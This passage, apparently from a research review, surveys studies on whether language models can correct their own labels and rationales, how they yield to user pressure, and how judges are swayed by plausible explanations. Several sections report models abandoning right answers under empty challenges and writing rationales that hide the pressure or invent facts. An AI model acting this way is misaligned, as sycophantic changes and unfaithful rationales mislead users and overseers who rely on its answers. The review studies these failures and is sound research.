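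Finding an error in a rationale is not enough to justify changing the label. In the same data, PaLM 2 answered 45 of the 300 logical deduction puzzles correctly, and at least 39 of those 45 solutions contained a mistake. A reviser that treated every real mistake as a sign of a wrong answer would have reconsidered nearly all the correct answers on that task.

To test repair on its own, Tyen and colleagues told a program where the first mistake was. The program deleted that step and everything after it, had PaLM 2 write the step again until it came out differently (up to eight attempts), and let the model finish. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. Here are the shares of wrong answers repaired and right answers broken, in percent:

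| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Giving the model the true location of the error helped on every task, and on most it roughly doubled the repair rate or more. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, since PaLM 2 failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers even with the location. For tracking objects, the break-even starting accuracy is about 87%, and Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

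PaLM 2 received no critique in this experiment, only another try at the point where the error was. *On the self-verification limitations of large language models*, by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, reports a similar pattern for GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning problems, chosen because a program can check the answers reliably. Performance collapsed when GPT-4 criticised its own solutions and rose when a sound checker verified them. Asking GPT-4 again after each failed check, without explaining what was wrong, kept most of the gain, so the content of the criticism mattered much less than the checker's verdict.

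In REFINEBENCH, too, models fixed most faults once they had a list of them. GPT-4 failed at checking its own graph colourings, but newer models have not failed in the same way on similar work. Those that Stav and colleagues tested almost never changed a right answer to a satisfiability problem into a wrong one.

### The same error under another speaker's name

A model that doesn't correct an error may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but fail to act. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to distinguish these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply, where software inserts it and the model continues from there. The simplest items ask for 1 + 1 and supply the answer 3. Others insert a faulty step into a longer mathematical solution.

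Let *P*(own) be the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *P*(user) the share when the error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − *P*(own) / *P*(user).

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. Tsui found a similar average, 64.5%, for 14 open models without reasoning training.

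Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word adds no information about the problem, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct the error. Tsui traces the failure to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people write demonstrations without mistakes in them. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%.

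This is good evidence that models sometimes fail to use what they know, but less direct evidence about critique and revision. Nobody asked the models to check anything, and a model that has just written "The answer is 3" has already done what the conversation asked of it. Every item also contained an error, so the results can't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. A developer would have to add the word to both right and wrong drafts.

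Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, did ask for a check. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, as the output of a tool, or as an entry in a system memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim. The table gives the percentage of 30 tasks on which it did:

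| Model and task | Only in own reasoning | Repeated as user message | Repeated as memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

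Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim explains the effect by giving away its location. Repeating it inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart from the text accounts for some of the effect, though. For Qwen2.5-72B, brackets or tags with no speaker attached raised the rate from 16.7% to as much as 40.0%, and presenting the claim as a memory entry raised it to 70.0%. General warnings didn't work. When the prompt included a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen named the false claim on just one task in 30.

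Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but lack a practised way of rejecting their own earlier words. That seems right for these errors, but changing the speaker improves labels less than the table suggests. During the audit, the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. When the researchers scored final answers instead of explicit rejections, changing the speaker made no statistically significant difference, although with 30 tasks they could have missed a moderate one. On this evidence, changing the speaker makes models more likely to say what was wrong, but it may not make the final label more correct.

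Attribution affected answers more when the model was not asked for an audit. In a separate arithmetic test, Qwen adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when it came from its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside source.

A model's leniency towards its own work seems to depend more on where the text sits in the conversation than on what the model is told about its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models were more lenient towards work they had just produced, but stating who had written it made little difference. An easy precaution to try is therefore to paste the rationale into a new conversation as the user's text and ask for the critique there. Similarly, in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave marks closer to the human ones than the copy inside the loop did.

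### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors allow a clean experiment, but they may be much easier for a model to find than its own errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in reasoning models, which write a long private chain of thought before they answer. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On 55% to 78% of the school arithmetic problems, the mistake spread through the reasoning to a wrong conclusion, but the model still gave the right final answer. They call this hidden self-correction. It also occurred on newly written problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it.

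The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of 1.9% for the smallest DeepSeek model on school arithmetic and below 1% in every other case. But those rates are shares of all questions, including the many on which the reasoning was right. The smallest model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of the questions, so it recovered from about 11% of its errors. The same calculation gives between 0% and 9% for the other models and tests.

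Tsui reached a similar figure with a different method. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when the same text came from the user. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, but it is still far lower than the 64.5% would lead a reader to expect.

The likely reason is a selection effect. Researchers plant errors in problems the model can mostly solve, so it can correct them with knowledge it already has. The model's own errors tend to occur on problems it can't solve or points where it holds a false belief, and it faces the same difficulty when it reviews its answer. Jiang and colleagues found much the same when they replaced models' own wrong answers with more obviously wrong ones, and the models then chose well. Attributing the rationale to someone else can remove one obstacle to detecting errors, but for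 natural errors that obstacle seems to be the smaller one.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

If the errors that remain are the hard ones, better models should find self-correction harder. Li reports exactly this and calls it the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models attempted 500 of the longer GSM8K problems. Li then took each model's wrong answers and measured how often the model called its answer wrong, how often it repaired the answer when asked to check it, and how often it did so with a hint about which step was faulty:

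| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |

The paradox rests on very few cases. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and 3 more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

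Even if the difference is real, it need not mean that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, because the models were correcting different errors. DeepSeek failed only 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 138 of the 168 that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Many of GPT-3.5's errors were therefore on easier problems, some of which it could probably have solved on another try. Li similarly argues that stronger models are left with deeper errors of logic and interpretation. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A fair comparison would give every model the same errors to correct.

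Later results are mixed. Gemini Pro, the most accurate of the models that Stav and colleagues tested, repaired about 9% of its errors on the open-ended reasoning questions, while the others repaired 14% to 24%. But its repair rate was among the highest on multiple-choice questions and satisfiability problems.

The detection column is hard to interpret because Li showed the models only wrong answers, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may partly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect", and without its false alarm rate we can't tell whether its revisions would have raised or lowered accuracy. Claude, by contrast, repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected. Presumably it solved some problems afresh without noticing that the first solution was wrong, which is closer to resampling than to critique.

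The hints reduced repairs for the two weaker models. This seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues because they supplied the error's true location, while Li supplied the model's own guess. A wrong guess leads the model to change a correct step, so the two results together suggest that the usefulness of a model's critique depends on how accurately it locates the error.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

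Some of these limits have largely disappeared in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces, had a blind spot of −5% to 11% on Tsui's three tests, compared with 32% to 69% for the ordinary model it was trained from. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, with 10 to 13 tasks per condition, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted claim every time, regardless of who had supposedly made it. These models have learned to write "Wait" unprompted, so they now do much of the critique before giving a first answer.

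That leaves less for a separate round of revision to correct. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied a range of correction methods to eleven models and found that DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a reasoning model, stayed close to its initial accuracy on most tests. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved on most of them, but its initial accuracy was unusually low, at only 63% on school arithmetic, so unfinished or unreadable first answers may explain part of the improvement.

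They also measured repair and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. When it used a method that looks up evidence, it repaired 47.1% and broke 4.5%. By the break-even rule, the first method helps a labeller that starts below about 84% accuracy, and the second helps one that starts below about 91%. Both results are much better than any that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. But the answers came from several models, so Claude was partly correcting other models' mistakes, and its rates on its own answers might well be lower.

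Newer models also remain unreliable judges of their own rationales. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write rationales and then judge them. In one test, the model had to give a right answer with a wrong reason and later say whether the reason was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the writing and the judging, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could reflect a failure in either step, because a model told to write a wrong reason may have written a valid one. Either way, a developer could not use GPT-5's verdict on such a rationale to determine whether it matched the instruction.

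A model may also explain an error well without having been able to find it. In Lee's experiment with handwritten exam answers, the researcher revealed the truth at the end of most sessions and asked the models to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model, and usually seemed to be admitting that it had relied on them. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six models. Because such explanations come after someone has supplied the answer, they are not evidence that the model could have found the error itself.

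High agreement between a model's rationale and its later verdict doesn't show that the rationale is correct either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with how often each model repeated physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark accuracy. The study covered only ten models and one medical dataset, so the link may not hold elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model that is consistently wrong about a symptom will make the error in its rationale and then accept it when checking the rationale.

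## Whether revision follows evidence or pressure

Asking a model to criticise a rationale can itself suggest that the rationale is wrong. Huang and colleagues' prompt did this explicitly by telling models to find problems with their answers, and "Are you sure?" does it implicitly. A model that changes its label after such a message may have found an error, or it may only be following the suggestion.

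It can be reasonable for a model to treat a critique request as a sign that its label is wrong. A moderator who knows the forum well will question wrong labels far more often than right ones, so a label the moderator questions may well be wrong. But when a program sends the same critique request for every comment, the request is no evidence that any particular label is wrong. Models presumably learned what "Are you sure?" means from people, who seldom ask it at random, whereas a critique step usually includes it every time.

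Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe, at the expense of the truth. A revision is sycophantic when the model changes a label or rationale to suit a challenge or stated opinion that contains no new evidence.

### Giving way and updating

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of answer change by whether the first answer was right and what the second message contains. A pressure message expresses disagreement without adding information, and an evidence message adds relevant information, such as a passage from a reference work.

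- Unsupported yielding: the first answer was right, and after a pressure message the model gives a wrong one.
- Rational updating: the first answer was wrong, and after an evidence message the model gives the right one.

The first rate is how often a model abandons a right answer under pressure, and the second is how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. Neither rate covers the cases where a model may correct a wrong answer after a challenge that offers no evidence, or abandon a right one because of convincing but misleading evidence.

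The second omission affects what "rational" means. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that an update is warranted if the support available at the time justified it, whatever the reference label turns out to be. By this standard, a model updates reasonably when it follows a credible source, even into an error, but not when it gives in to an unsupported challenge and happens to be right. This seems the better definition of good reasoning, but a developer who wants correct labels still has to count both the reasonable errors and the unwarranted changes that turn out correct.

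The four open models that Ma and colleagues tested often abandoned right answers under pressure and often corrected wrong ones after seeing a reference note. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned a much smaller share of its right answers (17.1%) and corrected nearly as large a share of its wrong ones (53.7%). The pressure message both disagreed with the model and named a wrong answer. All four models corrected fewer errors when the user presented the reference note as a personal opinion, so they were not simply deferring to the user.

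### The first challenge experiments

The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). Ten models answered classification questions and then faced one of five challenges. Over 67,640 conversations, they changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

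All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Revision therefore depended partly on whether an answer was correct. But because 88.4% of GPT-4's initial answers were right, it lost more correct answers through revision than it gained.

In the same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy across several commercial assistants and traced it partly to training on human preferences, since people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. This made it natural to treat any change under challenge as a fault to remove. But the FlipFlop models had little room to check anything before deciding. Their replies were limited to 200 tokens, and half of their replies to the challenge were no longer than 36 words.

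### Room to reason before the final answer

Lee, who applied the break-even rule to models facing a doubtful user, tested whether that room matters. The questions had four options each and came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The models were Qwen3 in three sizes, with its private reasoning mode switched off, and OLMo-2 7B. The procedure had four steps:

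1. The model has to answer at once. A program supplies the words "The answer is (" and reads which letter the model considers most probable.
2. The user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
3. The model replies freely, up to a fixed number of tokens.
4. The program adds "Final answer: (" and reads the letter again.

Reading the letter this way avoids a problem from Lee's pilot runs, in which software that searched the reply for a letter often picked up options the model had only mentioned. The results, in percent except for the token limits and the change in points, were:

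| Model and test | Token limit | First accuracy | Repair rate | Break rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 12.3 | 8.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 13.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 21.8 | 13.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 43.1 | 12.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 21.3 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
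| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 49.6 | 3.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 27.3 | 16.9 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 33.7 | 19.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 36.8 | 12.8 | −1.2 |

Qwen3-4B lost 1.3 points on MMLU when its replies were limited to 96 tokens, which is within the margin of error, but gained 5.7 points with a limit of 1,024, which is well outside it. Of 1,000 questions, the longer replies corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right answers to wrong ones. Half of these replies ran to 396 tokens or more, so the short limit usually stopped the model in the middle of its reasoning, and the program then recorded whichever answer the model favored at that point. OLMo-2's changes are all within the margin of error.

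OLMo-2's concessions were a poor guide to whether it would change its answer. It opened 80% of its full replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. When it had to answer immediately after the challenge, it never changed an answer. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had first given a probability of at least 90%, even when it had room to reason in a full reply.

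However, the gain may come entirely from the added reasoning. The models gave their first answers without reasoning and their second after up to 1,024 tokens of it, and Lee did not test long reasoning without a challenge. The experiment also used only small models compressed to run on a laptop, one wording of the challenge, and multiple-choice questions.

In a small test, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenged six models on 100 questions with known answers, using the same words as Lee. Each model was tested both answering directly and reasoning step by step from the start. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came before the challenge. Reasoning raised the accuracy of its first answers from 62% to 72%, and the challenge then added only 2 points. When it answered directly, the challenge lowered its accuracy from 62% to about 54%.

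Results for the other models varied. After the challenge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88% to 60% when it reasoned step by step, but only from 81% to 75% when it answered directly. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons privately before it answers, rose by 7 to 10 points either way. Some of the percentages are impossible with exactly 100 answers, so a few replies must have been left out of the scoring, but that can't account for Claude's 28-point loss. More reasoning can evidently lead a model to correct a wrong answer or to abandon a right one.

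### When an empty challenge only does harm

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, reached nearly the opposite result from Lee's. Tran separated what a user does in the second message (ask again, agree, object) from any answer that the message contains. Qwen2.5-7B first gave short answers to 200 trivia questions, of which 119 were right. Then it received one of several messages:

| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
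|---|---|---|
| Answer again, and change only if sure | 0 | 5 |
| "Yes, that's correct", then answer again | 2 | 8 |
| An objection with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| The right answer, with no objection | 57 | 10 |
| A wrong answer, with no objection | 1 | 77 |

The empty objection, which offered no alternative answer, cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. Tran concludes that the answer in the message affects the model's answer and the user's stance does not. This holds for repairs, since only the right answer produced many of them, but not for breaks, since the empty objection did almost as much damage as a wrong answer.

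Of the 81 errors that remained after one request to answer again, further requests corrected 2 and starting a new chat corrected none. The new chat was a weak test because the model always chose its most probable words and so tended to give the same answer to the same question. But across four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected between 67% and 76% of such errors, while one that lacked it corrected at most 12% and also turned many right answers wrong. For one model, irrelevant sentences cut accuracy from 100% to 30% on questions it had answered correctly.

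Several differences in design could explain the disagreement with Lee. Tran's models gave brief answers without reasoning, so the closest comparison is with Lee's 96-token replies. The repair rates are similar, at 15% (12 of 81) for Tran and 12.3% for Lee's Qwen3-4B on MMLU. But Tran's break rate was 60%, against 8.4% for Qwen3-4B, so reply length can explain Tran's low repair rate but not most of the difference in break rates.

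The format of the questions probably explains some of the difference. If a model abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks randomly from the other three, it will be right a third of the time. Open trivia questions have countless wrong answers, so abandoning one seldom leads to the right answer. Seeing the options may also help the model keep a right answer, since it can compare that answer with specific alternatives. And reasoning helps little when the model doesn't know a fact, such as who wrote a book. The two experiments also used different generations of Qwen, and nobody has run both designs on the same model.

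Labelling falls somewhere between the two. The model chooses from a few options it can see, as in Lee's questions, but judging whether a comment is hostile may take as little reasoning as answering a trivia question. Tran also warns that these tests didn't include a prompt to reason step by step, so they don't show that careful reconsideration would fail.

### Long rebuttals and side-by-side judging

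A critique usually includes reasons for its objection, and those reasons may be bad. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's argument as a reply from the user. That model's original answer was right in about half the pairs, and in the rest the rebuttal supported the right answer.

They varied how much of the rival's reasoning the user supplied, and they also tried casual wording. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side and had to judge which was more accurate. Averaged over eight models, it adopted the rival answer this often, in percent:

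| Form of the disagreement | When its own answer was right | When its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rival answer only | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Rival answer with half the reasoning | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| Rival answer with full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 |
| Side-by-side judging | 31.1 | 55.7 |

Adding the full reasoning raised acceptance by 35 points when the rebuttal was right and by 29 points when it was wrong, so most of the added persuasiveness did not depend on correctness. The most persuasive message was a flat assertion that gave no reasons.

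The models did respond somewhat to the quality of the arguments. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the arguments in 319 of the pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when a model accepted it, and 2.6 points lower when the model rejected it. In Kim and Khashabi's logs, models that accepted a rebuttal seldom apologised. Instead they distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer, so a reader who saw only the final rationale would not know there had been a disagreement.

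Seven of the eight models switched less often when judging side by side, while GPT-4o-mini switched more often. This format also produced the widest gap between good and bad switches. Kim and Khashabi describe the 24.6-point gap as a gain in accuracy, but with half the original answers right, the actual gain is about 12 points. By the break-even rule, each of the six forms would help only if fewer than about two-thirds of the disputed answers were originally right.

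For critique and revision, this suggests presenting the draft and the revision as two candidates and asking for a verdict in a new conversation, instead of automatically keeping the revision. It also suggests that a long, fluent critique can change a label from right to wrong almost as easily as from wrong to right. However, Kim and Khashabi's rebuttals came from a user, and a model may weigh its own critique differently.

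### Rationales that hide the pressure

Reasoning seems to protect labels from a stated opinion better than from a challenge. In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to the original question, such as "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious what you think." Qwen2.5-7B followed the suggestion on 38.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly, but on only 8.2% when it reasoned step by step. When the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", the rate was 83.9% without reasoning and 20.7% with it. Five of the six models followed suggestions less often when they reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again did worse with reasoning, with its rate of following the user's suggestion rising from 8.1% to 17.2%.

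When a model followed the suggestion anyway, its reasoning tended to obscure this. On questions with known answers, the most common pattern was a rationale that supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one. In one algebra problem, the user suggested 12.5. Qwen tried a value in its equation, found that it didn't work, still called it the solution, calculated a final result of 2, and then chose 12.5. In other cases, the models invented facts. On questions of opinion, they mostly listed the advantages of the suggested choice and left out its drawbacks.

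Feng and colleagues compared reasoning written with and without the suggestion and found little difference in length, sentence structure, vocabulary or sentiment. Even when step-by-step reasoning kept a model from following a suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. A reader can therefore catch the algebra error by checking the steps, but can't tell from a rationale's style whether the model wrote it to please someone.

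Something similar can happen when models act as judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open models to compare two summaries of a document. Each summary had a tag naming its supposed source, either a language model or an older extraction program. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, which differed only in wording. Two human annotators judged more than 90 of 100 pairs to be ties, so a judge relying on evidence should have ignored the tags.

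In one condition, the judge gave a verdict with the tags swapped and was then shown the correct tags. It changed its verdict 76% to 85% of the time under two ordinary prompts, one asking for a direct verdict and one listing criteria to consider. Tapwal and colleagues propose a prompt that makes the judge write notes with quoted evidence, fix those notes, score each summary from them, and only then give a verdict. With that prompt, the judge changed its verdict 5% to 22% of the time.

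The difference is less impressive than it looks. The rates count every change of verdict, including changes away from the answer the new tag favoured, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which way the false tags had pushed the verdicts. The direct prompt never produced a tie, so the judge had to pick a winner between nearly equal answers, and even a slight influence could change its verdict. The proposed prompt returned a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs even without tags. A tie is the right verdict for most of these pairs, but the results don't show whether the prompt would protect a judgment when one answer is better.

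Tapwal and colleagues also compared a judge's explanations with and without misleading tags on pairs where the verdict stayed the same. They report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). By their formula, scores that high would mean the two explanations were closer to opposites than to unrelated texts, which is hard to believe for two comments on the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure they also define.

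Their other figures are more plausible. When they padded one summary with redundant text, explanations for verdicts that stayed the same changed by 0.14 to 0.18 under the direct prompt, 0.22 to 0.28 under the criteria prompt, and 0.08 to 0.11 under the proposed one. The explanations changed most under the criteria prompt, which was meant to constrain the judge. So a rationale can change to suit an irrelevant cue while the label stays the same, which bears on faithfulness as well as pressure.

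### Resisting pressure at the cost of evidence

Training or instructing models to stand firm can also make them ignore good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure. On a fact-checking test, yielding without good evidence fell by 32.9 points, but updating in response to good evidence also fell, by 53.7. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6. Training on both goals together worked better, though every model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four tests.

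Shapira and colleagues found the same link in recent commercial models. They added an assertion to each question that contradicted the model's usual answer and varied who made it. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the assertion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it was also far less likely to accept the trustworthy source's assertion. Prompts that warned against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they lowered the influence of both the user and the source.

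Whether Opus or Sonnet did better here depends on how we define good updating. Half of the assertions corrected a wrong answer the model had given, and the other half contradicted a right one. A model that adopts 98% of them therefore fixes nearly all of its errors but abandons nearly all of its right answers, which leaves its accuracy where it started. By Shapira and colleagues' definition, Sonnet still updated well, because it had good reason to trust the source. A developer with a dependable source, such as a forum's archive of past rulings, would want Sonnet's behaviour, while one whose critic is often wrong would prefer Opus's.

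The experiments also suggest that seeking approval only partly explains why models defer. They followed the user's wrong belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. They followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. If models defer largely because they give a claim too much weight, telling the reviser how reliable the critic has been may work better than telling it not to please anyone, although Shapira and colleagues did not test this on critiques.

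Lee's work on the models' internals hints that the trade-off is worst when a model can't finish reasoning. When answers were read immediately after the challenge, changing Qwen3-4B's internal activations stopped it from abandoning right answers but also cut its repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee also trained a simple classifier on those activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. With short replies, the same classifier helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if both came from one general readiness to change. With 1,024-token replies, it did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence.

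## Whether judges and human raters mistake convincing rationales for correct ones

Developers often check labels by having a model or a person read them together with their rationales. A rationale can help the judge tell right labels from wrong ones, or it can make the judge more likely to accept any label. If revising rationales has only the second effect, judges will accept more wrong labels.

### Better discrimination or greater readiness to accept

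Suppose a judge who sees only labels accepts 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Here are two things that might happen when the judge also sees rationales:

| What the judge sees | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Rationales that improve discrimination | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |
| Rationales that only increase readiness | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |

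The last two columns come from signal detection theory. It assumes that every label looks right to the judge to some degree, and that the judge accepts the labels that look right enough to pass a threshold. Let *H* be the share of right labels the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong labels. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area below it, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

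Discrimination, *d′*, measures how well the judge can tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the judge's threshold for accepting a label. When *c* is lower, the judge accepts more labels, both right and wrong.

A developer who checked only the right labels would see the same improvement in both cases, from 70% to 85%. The judge's overall accuracy can also mislead. If 90% of the labels are right, the judge who only became more willing to accept labels goes from 70% to 81.5% correct verdicts, but also goes from accepting 30 of every 100 wrong labels to accepting 50.

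### Explanations for answers about images

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured both effects in 14 models that can judge images as well as text. The judges saw a medical image, a chart or a picture that tends to provoke false descriptions, along with a question and another model's answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Only the text accompanying the answers changed.

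A plain explanation was a justification that the model wrote after the answer. A reasoning trace was text it wrote together with the answer. In a further condition, the model rewrote the trace using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or an expert's endorsement. On average, the judges accepted these shares of the answers, in percent:

| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
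|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 57.6 |
| Plain explanation | 87.4 | 70.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3 | 71.4 |
| Trace rewritten to persuade | 87.4 | 70.1 |

Almost all of the change was in how readily the judges accepted answers. Their criterion for accepting an answer fell by 0.39 with plain explanations and 0.45 with reasoning traces, while their discrimination between right and wrong answers rose by less than 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed that the judges were accepting about 13 more of every 100 wrong answers.

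The explanation had to be about the answer to have this effect. Generic text about "key visual elements" made the judges slightly less likely to accept an answer, and a trace from a different question made them much less likely to. Plausible explanations also changed some of the judges' firmest verdicts. With one added, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

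The rewritten traces are the closest thing here to revision, and they persuaded the judges no better than the originals did. Other models rated how much rhetoric each technique added, and those ratings did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers the judges accepted. This counts against the idea that revision sways judges by making a rationale sound surer. Any specific, coherent explanation seems to have been enough to persuade these judges, and a first draft usually provides one. But the rewriter had to keep the same evidence and stay within 100 words. A revision that adds detail or answers an objection might well persuade more.

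The averages don't show how widely the judges differed. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers when it saw no explanation and 12.5% when it saw a reasoning trace. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without, but explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers on a separate set of questions.

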